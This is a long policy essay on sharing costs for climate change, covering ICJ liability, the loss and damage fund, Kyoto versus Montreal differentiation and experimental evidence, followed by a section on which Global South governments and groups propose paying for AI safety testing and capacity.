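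Suppose that a cyclone does $100 million of damage to an island, and that scientists attribute half of this to climate change. One country has caused 20% of the warming, and with proper care it would have prevented a quarter of the emissions responsible. A court that simply multiplied these shares would award:

$100 million × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = $2.5 million

The Court did not endorse this formula or any other. Because several states contributed to the same harm, judges in a real case might hold one wrongdoer responsible for more than its own share. But the example shows how far legal liability can fall below a climate debt. Under polluter pays, which does not require fault, the country would owe $10 million.

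Scientists can now estimate the first two shares, though studies that trace damage to individual countries have wide margins of error. The last share depends on a legal judgement that no court has yet made for a state's emissions.

The Court does make it easier for states to bring a claim. *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) discusses its finding that some climate duties are owed to all states. A country that has suffered no special damage could therefore demand that a large emitter stop breaching them. Small islands do not need to bring every case themselves, but they get no special remedies, because the judges held that the rules on reparation are the same for all injured states, however vulnerable.

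Finding a court is a bigger obstacle. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its authority, either in general or for the treaty concerned. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China, Russia and Saudi Arabia have none in force. Britain, Germany and Japan accept the Court's authority, with exceptions, so they are easier to sue than the two largest emitters, China and the United States.

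### The vote in New York

Vanuatu then asked the General Assembly to endorse the opinion. According to allAfrica (2026), the resolution passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. Australia, Germany, France and Britain voted in favour, and India, Turkey, Qatar and Nigeria abstained, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*.

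Most of western Europe supported the resolution and India abstained, so the vote did not simply set the South against the North. The western European states may have felt able to support the resolution because it does not name a debtor or a sum. India's abstention is more surprising, because it has argued for historical responsibility since 1991. One possible reason is that the main customary duty the Court identified applies to every state, including a large emitter such as India.

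The Nation's *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling* reports that the American delegate complained of "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels and saw no basis for the further report the resolution requests from the UN Secretary-General. Before the vote, the United States had urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution.

The opinion has had less influence on the climate talks, where Saudi Arabia can block a text. At the 2025 COP in Brazil, Saudi Arabia called any mention of the opinion a "red, red line". At COP31, the parties failed to agree on a final pact. They reviewed the fund's progress, according to Hürriyet Daily News, but left contributions voluntary.

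### Instalment or gift?

Many campaigners see the fund as a first payment on a debt, and its history supports this view. Countries that had done little to cause the warming demanded compensation, and the fund grew out of those demands and would probably not exist without them. It gives grants, and the countries that receive them help to run it.

Almost everything in the rules of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) indicates that contributions are not payments on a debt. Nobody has set the share each government owes, so a government that gives nothing has not missed a payment, as a debtor would have. The fund's largest contributor is not among the countries that campaigners regard as debtors, and the size of a grant does not depend on who caused the damage.

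Toussaint compares the fund with a definition of climate reparations by the legal scholar Maxine Burkett, which requires an apology, an award that gives the apology weight and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. The fund could at best provide the award. John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told Congress in 2023 that the United States would not pay reparations under any circumstances. Persaud, who wanted the fund to succeed, also rejected the word, saying that reparations "imply payment for past deeds", while the fund pays for recovery.

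US aid to Nepal suggests how much a payment's label can matter to a donor. In September 2026 the United States announced $31 million for flood recovery there, more than the loss and damage fund later earmarked. The Trump administration was willing to pay for climate-related damage in a poor country as long as it chose the country, the amount and the terms.

Governments sometimes make a third kind of payment, called *ex gratia*, in which they give money to people they have harmed without accepting that they had to pay. In 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million after fallout from a nuclear test in the Marshall Islands had contaminated Japanese fishermen, and stated that the payment had nothing to do with legal liability. *Ex gratia* is probably the closest description of what Germany or Britain gives the FRLD, because it treats the money as a response to harm and is consistent with all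 the disclaimers since Paris. It fits the Emirates' payment less well, since they have contributed much less to the warming.

Calling the payments *ex gratia* would not prevent a later claim. Countries that receive a grant have not agreed to drop their legal rights, and a court could still find that a contributor owed compensation. The court might then deduct what the contributor had already paid for the same damage, but the deduction would be tiny at the fund's present size.

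The fund's board plans to begin a formal fundraising round in 2027, according to News Ghana's *Loss and Damage Fund Approves US$250 Million for Climate-Hit Nations*. Developing countries could use that round to ask for a scale of contributions like the one AOSIS proposed in 1991. Such a scale would not require anyone to admit liability, but the country that would owe the most under it may have left the UN climate convention by then.

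## Did differentiation by historical responsibility help or hinder cooperation?

The world emits roughly two thirds more fossil CO2 a year than it did when governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Critics of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) think the climate treaties made this worse by dividing countries into two groups and requiring almost nothing of one of them. Defenders blame the rich countries for not meeting their obligations under this division.

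Governments did not adopt Brazil's formula at Kyoto, so neither side can cite a treaty that divided emissions cuts according to past emissions. The record shows how assigning cuts to a fixed list of countries worked, which is only indirect evidence about differentiation by historical responsibility.

### The case against the list

China's fossil CO2 emissions nearly tripled between 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, and 2012, when its first commitment period ended. The protocol did not require China to slow them. A country outside Annex I had no reason to volunteer for a target, since it would have given up its exemption and received nothing in return.

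The list also gave heavy industry a reason to move. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not lower its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. If they are right, emissions in other countries mostly offset the domestic cuts.

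In the United States, the exemption gave opponents of climate policy an argument that did not depend on doubting the science. A senator from a coal state could oppose Kyoto as unfair to American workers, who would compete with Chinese factories that faced no emissions limits. Bush used the same argument when he abandoned the treaty.

Some critics in the South instead complained that the exemption protected rich people in poor countries. Greenpeace's *Hiding Behind the Poor* (2007) made this case about India, whose government argued that low average emissions per person excused the country from limits. Greenpeace's Indian branch surveyed 819 people in seven income classes. According to Rediff's *Highest income group is largest carbon emitter in India* (2007), people earning more than 30,000 rupees a month, about 1% of the population, emitted 4.5 times as much CO2 per person as the poorest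 class, which made up 38%.

Menon's *Greenpeace asks India to check emissions* reported that Greenpeace had called on India to give up its demand for different treatment. In its own summary, however, Greenpeace accepted India's right to demand CBDR from other countries but said India also had to look at unequal emissions at home.

The survey is better evidence for a complaint about fairness within India than for the idea that the rich were hiding a large quantity of emissions. If no class emitted less per person than the poorest, the top 1% caused at most 4.5% of the emissions Greenpeace measured. In Greenpeace's chart, the top class also emits less per person than the average in the EU, Mexico or Chile. However, a survey of 819 people probably missed the very rich, so the real gap between rich and poor may have been wider.

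### The case for it

Defenders of the exemption argue that there would have been no treaty without it. Climate talks work by consensus, and in the 1990s no large developing country was willing to accept a limit on its emissions. A text that imposed one would have failed or applied only to the countries already in Annex I.

Even proposals that required much larger cuts from rich countries could seem unfair in India. In 2007 the UN Development Programme suggested that developed countries cut their emissions by 80% by 2050 and developing countries by 20%. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, the deputy head of India's Planning Commission, called this "fundamentally misconceived", according to IPS News. An Indian critic quoted in the same article said one American emitted as much as 19 Indians. By that figure, the American would still emit almost five times as much as an Indian after the proposed cuts.

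On this view, the rich countries broke the bargain. They were supposed to cut emissions first and help others to follow, but the United States never joined Kyoto, Canada withdrew with its emissions far above its target, and the promised $100 billion a year in climate finance arrived late. Developing countries broke no promise, because the Berlin Mandate had exempted them from new commitments.

Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention, as the defenders often point out, but this is little evidence of whether developing countries would have joined a treaty that required emissions cuts. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that a treaty can easily attract members by requiring little of them.

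### What happened after the list

The Paris Agreement is a rough test of both cases, because it does not sort countries into annexes. If the United States stayed out of Kyoto because China was exempt, it should have stayed in Paris, where China has had a target from the start. Instead, it has left twice. When Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he complained that the agreement let China increase its emissions for years. American opponents kept complaining about China after its exemption ended, which suggests that for many of them the complaint was more a convenient argument than the real reason.

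The exemption still had some effect, since Obama could hardly have joined Paris if Xi had not announced a target in 2014.

Almost all developing countries joined the Paris Agreement without an exemption, so the defenders were also wrong to predict that these countries would take part only if they were exempt. But Paris let them choose their own targets, and they might still have refused limits set by others.

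### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

Both cases assume that governments decide what to do partly by watching one another. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) doubt this in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*. They reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with policymakers for signs that fear of free-riding holds governments back. They reasoned that if it did, governments would match each other's efforts and do little until a treaty dealt with free-riders.

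Aklin and Mildenberger found little evidence that governments' climate policies depended on what other countries did or on whether a treaty was in place. The European Union, for example, launched its carbon market in 2005 even though the United States had abandoned Kyoto. They think conflict within countries explains climate policy at least as well as these international factors. In their account, some groups, such as coal miners and steel companies, lose from climate policy while others, such as wind developers, gain, and policy depends on which side wins the political conflict.

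Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding predict neither of those two patterns, so their absence is not evidence against free-riding. Suppose, for example, that four countries each gain $2 from every tonne that anyone cuts. Each country can cut its first tonne for $1, its second for $3, its third for $5 and its fourth for $7. A selfish government cuts one tonne without any treaty, because that tonne costs $1 and brings it $2. It stops there, although each of the next three tonnes would cost less than the $8 it would bring the four countries together. Every country would then be cutting emissions without a treaty while still free-riding.

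Selfish countries also won't necessarily match one another's cuts. In the example, a country cuts one tonne whatever the others do. If a further cut is worth less once others have cut, a country will cut less when others cut more. Melnick models both this effect and an opposite one, in which a government becomes more willing to adopt green policies after seeing them succeed abroad.

Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models, but their reply does not show that free-riding explains what governments have done. Aklin and Mildenberger also argued that free-riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour, and the reply does not refute this. If domestic conflict matters most, the exemption for China hindered cooperation mainly by giving American coal states and their allies a persuasive argument against it.

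Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, suggests another reason governments do too little: many have no strong incentive to act, whatever others do. Early action by some countries can change this by making later action cheaper. Germany's subsidies for solar panels in the 2000s, for instance, helped create the market in which prices fell, and India now builds solar plants because they are cheap. This is a practical argument for the 1992 requirement that developed countries "take the lead", but it applies to whichever countries can best afford expensive early technology, regardless of their past emissions.

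### Rich and poor players in the laboratory

Economists can't observe how the 1990s would have gone under a different treaty, but they can study a small version of the problem in an experiment. *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni et al., 2011) describes one in which 240 German students played in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose everything.

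In half of the groups, the experimenters fixed the first three rounds so that three players paid €4 per round and the other three paid nothing. When players could begin choosing freely, those who had paid had €28 each and the others still had €40. The richer players had more because they had not yet contributed, which is close to how Southern governments describe the North. In the remaining groups, everyone paid €2 in each of the first three rounds and had €34 left.

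| | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Equal players, no communication | 5 of 10 |
| Unequal players, no communication | 2 of 10 |
| Equal players who could announce plans | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players who could announce plans | 6 of 10 |

Players could depart from the plans they announced. In the successful unequal groups, the rich tended to signal early that they would pay more, and the gap between rich and poor had largely closed by the end. With only ten groups in each row, chance could explain the difference between five successes and two, so the success rates are less informative than how the groups succeeded.

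The pay-offs help to explain what happened. After the fixed rounds, an unequal group still needed €84.

| How the group raises the €84 | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays €14 | €26 | €14 |
| Rich pay €18 each, poor pay €10 | €22 | €18 |
| Rich pay €20 each, poor pay €8 | €20 | €20 |
| Nobody pays and all take the risk | €20 on average | €14 on average |

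If everyone pays the same, a poor player does no better on average than by letting the group fail. The same is true of a rich player if the rich make up fully for the first three rounds. Both gain only from a split between these two. So in this game a deal requires some differentiation, but full compensation for the past removes the rich players' selfish reason to accept one. A higher risk of disaster would widen the range of splits that both sides prefer to failure.

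Unequal groups do not always divide the effort fairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* found that, in a similar game, players who started with less money bore a disproportionate share of the effort.

Ponte et al. (2023) tested whether knowing about the past changes what people offer. A first generation of players produced wealth by emitting carbon, and a second generation inherited the wealth and negotiated over the cost of dealing with the emissions. When the heirs knew where the wealth and the costs had come from, heirs of the larger emitters offered to pay more and heirs of the smaller emitters offered to pay less. This is good evidence that ordinary people accept a version of historical responsibility, even when it means paying more themselves for emissions that were not their own. But the total may not grow if one side offers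 more and the other less.

### What voters in rich countries accept

Governments have to win support at home for any climate agreement. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports an experiment on which kinds of agreement people in four rich countries would support. In the summer of 2012, YouGov surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. Each person chose between two hypothetical agreements, four times. The researchers varied the agreements' features at random so they could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

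Bechtel and Scheve's *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), an earlier version, reports how an agreement's main features affected the chance that someone chose it.

| Change in the agreement | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of national income | −10 points |
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 2% | about −25 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 points |
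| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Countries pay by current emissions, past emissions or a rule that the rich pay more, instead of only the rich paying | +5 to +7 points |

For an American household, 1% of national income came to $107 a month. Cost mattered most, but people also disliked agreements that left poor countries out. By these estimates, an agreement in which 160 countries all paid according to their past emissions would be about 20 points more popular than one closer to Kyoto, in which 20 countries took part and only the rich paid.

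The emissions data do not support Bechtel and Scheve's view that developing countries would pay nearly the same under these two ways of sharing costs because developed countries were "almost entirely responsible" for past emissions. Annex I countries caused at most 62% of the warming on the counts described earlier, so a rule based on past emissions would charge developing countries more than a third of the cost. Voters may have liked the historical rule partly because developing countries would also have to pay.

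Later surveys also suggest that people care about others doing their part. For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout surveyed 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in April 2019 about a carbon tax. According to a summary by ECONtribute, a German research group, respondents were more willing to bear the cost if other countries contributed too.

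Conditional promises seem to work less well. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report experiments in ten large emitters, where a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional. Many developing countries make part of their Paris targets conditional on receiving money, in the spirit of Article 4.7 of the convention. They have good reason to, since they may not be able to pay for the cuts themselves, but such pledges probably do little to persuade voters elsewhere. Rich countries have used conditions too. In 2009 the EU offered to raise its 2020 target from 20% to 30% if others made comparable efforts, but it never raised the target.

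Appeals to history may also be a poor way to raise money. Good Authority's *What type of climate change funding for developing countries do Americans and Germans support?* concludes that stressing historical responsibility is unlikely to increase support for climate finance, although people in both countries accepted fairly large contributions from their own country. Voters may be more generous than negotiators assume. *Attitudes toward global policies* (2023) reports surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries and finds majority support for a global carbon price that would fund a basic income for everyone in the world. Such a scheme would move money from heavy emitters to light ones without requiring a tally of past emissions.

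All these surveys were about plans that nobody is about to carry out, so the majorities they found had not seen the advertising campaign that an industry would pay for if the plan were real. Bechtel and Scheve's study covered only rich democracies, so it cannot show what voters in India or Nigeria would accept.

### The rule that costs least

The fairness rules that a region seems to support in climate talks are generally the ones that would cost it least. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010), in *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations*, asked people involved in climate policy around the world which rules they thought each region supported, then compared the answers with estimates of how much each rule would cost each region.

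In an earlier version of their paper, Lange and colleagues reported that respondents thought the United States, Russia, and the G77 and China were acting out of self-interest, while the EU was trying to be fair and help the talks along. However, the EU's preferred rules served its own interests just as well.

The survey measured people's beliefs about governments, not what those governments wanted. An argument can also be correct even if it serves the government making it. A better test of whether a government believes in a principle is whether it still applies the principle when doing so costs it money. By the time of the Baku talks, China had emitted more in total than the EU, but it defended its exemption by citing the treaty's wording. Northern governments that now want China's past emissions to count had earlier blocked Brazil's attempt to measure every country's past emissions.

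### How the ozone treaty did it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of differentiation that worked. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges, foam and spray cans. As with CO2, industrial countries had caused most of the damage, and developing countries expected to use far more of the chemicals as they grew richer.

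| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who had lighter duties | Developing countries using less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person a year | All countries outside Annex I |
| What they had to do | The same cuts ten years later | No new cuts |
| Who paid | From 1990, a fund financed by industrial countries | Companies and governments that bought credits for emission cuts |
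| What happened to outsiders | Members stopped trading the chemicals with them | Nothing |

The consumption limit kept developing countries that already used a lot from claiming the delay, and it capped how far the others could expand during it. But the cap was generous enough that China and India, with about 1.9 billion people, could together have used around 570,000 tonnes a year. That was more than half of world production at the time, so industrial countries could not protect the ozone layer without them.

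China and India stayed out of the treaty in 1987 despite the delay. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay to repair it. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' incremental costs, such as those of switching a fridge factory to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on its executive committee, and decisions need a majority of both groups. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

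Industrial countries pay into this fund according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own costs, which depends mainly on national income. No one calculates how much each country damaged the ozone layer in the past. Gandhi's argument about blame probably helped to win the money, but under the rules that followed, current consumption determines which countries may comply later, and ability to pay determines which countries contribute.

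The order of events suggests that the fund mattered more than the delay for China and India. The trade measures probably mattered more to smaller countries that imported CFCs or exported goods containing them, because a country that stayed out of the treaty would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit for the treaty's success. The two effects are hard to separate because members were phasing in the trade bans in the same years that they set up the fund. In the four-country game, a payment of more than 3 would work as well as Nordhaus's tariff, whereas a delay would only postpone the loss.

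Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999 and end nearly all of it by 2010. Industrial countries therefore knew how long the exemption would last, and companies in developing countries knew when their market would disappear. In 2018, however, scientists reported that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced the production largely to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally set out to control.

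Ozone was also a much easier problem. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest were already working on substitutes. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that the ozone treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even acting alone, the country would have gained well over $1 trillion. The United States, which had the most power to start a treaty, therefore had no reason to free-ride on ozone. That has never been as clearly true of climate change.

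The fund also needed relatively little money, which made it easier to pay for everyone's incremental costs. It has approved somewhat more than $4 billion since 1991, while the climate goal agreed in Baku is $300 billion every year. Trade measures would be harder to copy for climate too, because governments can ban trade in a handful of chemicals, but nearly every product involves some CO2.

A later amendment to the ozone treaty is the closest thing to a direct test of the American objection to exempting China. In Kigali in 2016, governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Most industrial countries had to start cutting in 2019, China had to freeze its use in 2024, and India has until 2028. In 2022 the US Senate declared by 96 votes to none that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty. It then approved the amendment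 by 69 votes to 27, with China still on the slower schedule.

The senators disliked the exemption as much as their predecessors had in 1997, but this time China had its own schedule. American makers of refrigerants and air conditioners also wanted the amendment because they had already invested in the substitutes and expected to sell them abroad.

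## Who do Global South governments and groups say should pay for AI safety?

Developing countries won money to help protect the ozone layer partly because China and India refused to join the treaty without it. AI has no comparable global treaty, and Southern governments have been much vaguer about who should pay for AI safety. Campaign groups in the Global South have applied common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to AI by name. No government appears to have done so in English, Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese, although a passing mention in a speech would be easy to miss.

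AI safety research and testing cost money, companies lose income when governments limit what they may build or sell, and regulators need staff to enforce those limits. People harmed by AI may also need compensation. Southern governments often ask richer countries for money and technology, but mostly to build and use AI themselves.

### A demand for CBDR in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed international cooperation on AI. Shortly beforehand, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement with five demands, including that CBDR apply to that cooperation. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes the two as networks of developing-country groups concerned with digital rights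 and justice.

CIPESA (2026), a member organisation that works on digital policy in East and Southern Africa, published the full text. The networks complain that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while the South supplies the industry with critical minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour for training AI models. Time magazine reported in 2023, for example, that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The networks also want communities to decide how others use their data.

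In the paragraph on CBDR, the networks call AI's human and environmental costs a "common concern". They argue that international rules on trade, tax and intellectual property transfer wealth from South to North, which holds back digital infrastructure and institutions in developing countries. They propose "global commitments to underwrite" AI infrastructure and models under local leadership in the South.

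Beneficiary pays is the closest of the three cost-sharing rules to this argument. The networks think the South deserves investment because others have profited from its resources on unfair terms. They rely much less on the danger AI companies have created, and their case for investment would be just as good if AI were perfectly safe.

They don't name a debtor, an amount or a formula. Naming a debtor would be awkward, because they blame both Chinese and American corporations at the start of the statement but later describe a transfer of wealth from South to North, and it is unclear whether they count China as part of the South or the North.

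Another of the five demands, on holding companies to account, deals more directly with the costs of safety. The networks want a worldwide moratorium on selling and using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and software that identifies people from a distance. The companies that make these systems would lose sales. The networks also want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold multinational companies accountable for abuses in their supply chains, and make sure it covers AI. So they use CBDR to ask for development money, and look mainly to companies to bear the cost of safety.

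### What the networks left out

The networks want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a serious threat before there is proof of it. They connect the principle to human rights, democracy, the environment and discrimination. It could also cover catastrophes, but the networks do not mention AI systems escaping human control, helping someone make biological weapons or causing human extinction. According to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026), the alliance also wants red lines for developing AI systems as well as deploying them. A limit on development could stop a dangerous model before anyone released it.

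Some campaigners think talk of catastrophe draws attention from people AI is already hurting. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, complain that AI's risks often appear as "futuristic science-fiction-like scenarios", although researchers have already documented harms from predictive policing, facial recognition and AI-enabled violence against women. They are right about the evidence, but it is not much of a reason to leave catastrophe out of a statement about global justice. People in Lagos would suffer from a global catastrophe too, and they have even less say over what a laboratory in California builds than over which software their local police buy.

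### "A particularly strong responsibility"

Governments have come closest to accepting differentiated responsibilities for AI safety in one sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, agreed in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. In that sentence, 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and the European Union affirmed that those who develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including by testing them. The signatories also recognised that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

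The declaration resembles CBDR because the signatories thought everyone had a role in making AI safe but some had a larger one. But they placed the larger duty on "actors", which mostly means companies, and based it on what those companies are building now rather than on their wealth or past conduct. So a developer in Hangzhou has the same duty as one in San Francisco. The duty also covers only a developer's own systems, so a company that tested its models thoroughly would not have to help Kenya pay for a regulator. This is like making a factory pay for its own filters, which is one part of the polluter-pays principle. The declaration is not legally binding.

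### From safety to impact

India hosted the fourth summit in this series in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The governments there put more weight on sharing AI's benefits than those at Bletchley had. A policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, lists the seven themes of the New Delhi Declaration. One is "secure and trusted AI", and most of the others concern access, growth, skills and science.

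Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's statement but made no concrete commitment to regulate AI. Critics thought the text too generic to protect the public. By March, 92 countries had signed, according to the South Centre. The signatories took on no duty to pay for anything. They chose to cooperate through "voluntary and non-binding guidelines", according to Business Today (2026).

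In New Delhi, AI companies promised to share information about how people use AI and to improve tests of how well their systems work in different languages and cultures. The second promise is useful to the South because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Swahili. But it is narrower than the promise 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 to set limits on acceptable risk and not to release a model that exceeded them.

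### Money for access

The G77 and China bloc stated its position twice while governments were preparing for the Geneva meeting. In its January *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". In its May *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible financial resources". This wording is very close to that of the UN climate convention, which refers to "adequacy and predictability in the flow of funds".

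The G77 asks for the same three things on climate change, but there it also cites CBDR. It did not cite CBDR in either statement on AI. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. First, the climate treaties contain the principle, so the bloc only has to remind other governments of what they signed. For AI, it would have to win the argument again, against the United States, which tried to remove the phrase from a UN text on sustainable development in 2012. Second, a rule that gave heavier duties to countries whose companies build the riskiest systems would apply to China, and the bloc is unlikely to propose something that China opposes.

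In May the bloc also argued that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". It mentioned bias, surveillance and manipulation, but not loss of control. It wanted international rules to support development "rather than constrain" it, and objected to barriers that keep technology from developing countries. Together, these passages suggest firm rules for the companies that make AI and more freedom for countries that are catching up, which would be a kind of differentiated responsibility. But the bloc did not say this explicitly, and it did not object to voluntary funding. In January it welcomed a report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on "voluntary financing options".

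Guterres's main proposal is a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. Split equally among the G77's more than 130 members, it would give each about $23 million. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). The fund would be about 1% of that. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a larger plan, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to be raised from public, private and charitable sources.

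The leaders of BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. They wanted global AI governance to "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries, especially those in the Global South, while respecting national sovereignty. Cardoso (2025) reports in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that they also wanted countries to share technology and knowledge. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy similarly treats AI mainly as a tool for development, though minimising risks is one of its five priorities.

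China's foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity in 2025, according to Brasil de Fato, and opposed using it to preserve one country's dominance. In the climate debate, Agarwal and Narain had made a similar claim about the oceans and forests that absorb CO2. They used it to work out what each country owed, while China used it to argue for wider access to AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 proposed assistance to developing countries, but it also called for "equal rules" for all countries, which is almost the opposite of CBDR. Equal rules would suit a country that has frontier developers and does not want heavier duties than others.

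South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI governance as a shared responsibility because a few large economies should not decide the rules for everyone. Developing countries emphasise shared responsibility in the AI talks because they want a vote, whereas rich countries emphasised the "common" part of CBDR in the climate talks when they wanted China and India to cut emissions.

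### Testing systems that others built

The South Centre also wants developing countries to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". These institutions are a safety cost in the ordinary sense, and they matter most to countries that import their AI. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) gives examples of how imported systems fail: some facial recognition tools work less well on darker skin, and some medical AI is less reliable for certain ethnic groups. A health ministry needs local test data, and people who know how to use them, to find such failures before it buys a system.

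Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, find that public agencies often lack staff who can evaluate a model or write a sensible contract for one. In Cambodia, Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of the AI and largely determine the technical standards, which leaves regulators little room to enforce their own rules. Cai and Guan warn that a poor country that copies strict foreign rules without money or staff may only create paperwork. They conclude that "capability provision" is what matters, not "seats at the table".

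Most of the 92 countries that signed in New Delhi could not independently test a frontier model, so the long list of signatories does not prove inclusion, though some governments treat it as proof. The South Centre wants rich and poor countries to set testing standards together. It also supports the Global Fund and a requirement to share technology, but it has not said which countries should pay into the fund or how much.

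Testing at the border also protects against only some risks. A regulator in Nairobi could reject a biased system for screening loan applications, but it could do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control in another country or helped someone there make a biological weapon. Only the developers and the governments with authority over them can reduce those risks at the source.

### Catastrophe at the Security Council

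The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, spoke to the UN Security Council about AI on 23 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

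Developing countries were worried too, but they spoke more about power than about extinction. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others had written. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warning that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and make developing countries dependent on others. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired that year's General Assembly debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

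Guterres made the clearest call for differentiated effort that week. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he asked the countries at the forefront of AI to share information about emerging safety risks and to cooperate on testing and safeguards. He also compared AI with the climate crisis, calling them "chapters of the same story, the story of power". His request gives the leading countries, including both China and the United States, a special duty because of what they can do, which is the capacity reading of CBDR. Xi Jinping accepted a similar duty in Washington on 24 September, when he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

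The United States disagreed. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" global control of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to limit international cooperation to sharing good practice. In effect, each country would pay for its own regulators, whether or not it builds the systems they have to check, though Kratsios did not present his proposal as a rule for dividing costs.

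The table sorts these proposals by the cost they deal with.

| Cost | Who should bear it | Who proposed this |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Their developers | Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration |
| Testing frontier models | The leading countries, by cooperating | Guterres |
| Limits on development and use | Companies that sell high-risk systems | The two Southern networks |
| Capacity in the South | Developed countries in particular | G77 and China |
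| Capacity in the South | Contributors to a voluntary fund | Guterres, supported by the South Centre |
| Capacity in the South | Each government for itself | United States |
| Harm that AI causes | Companies, under a UN treaty | The two Southern networks |

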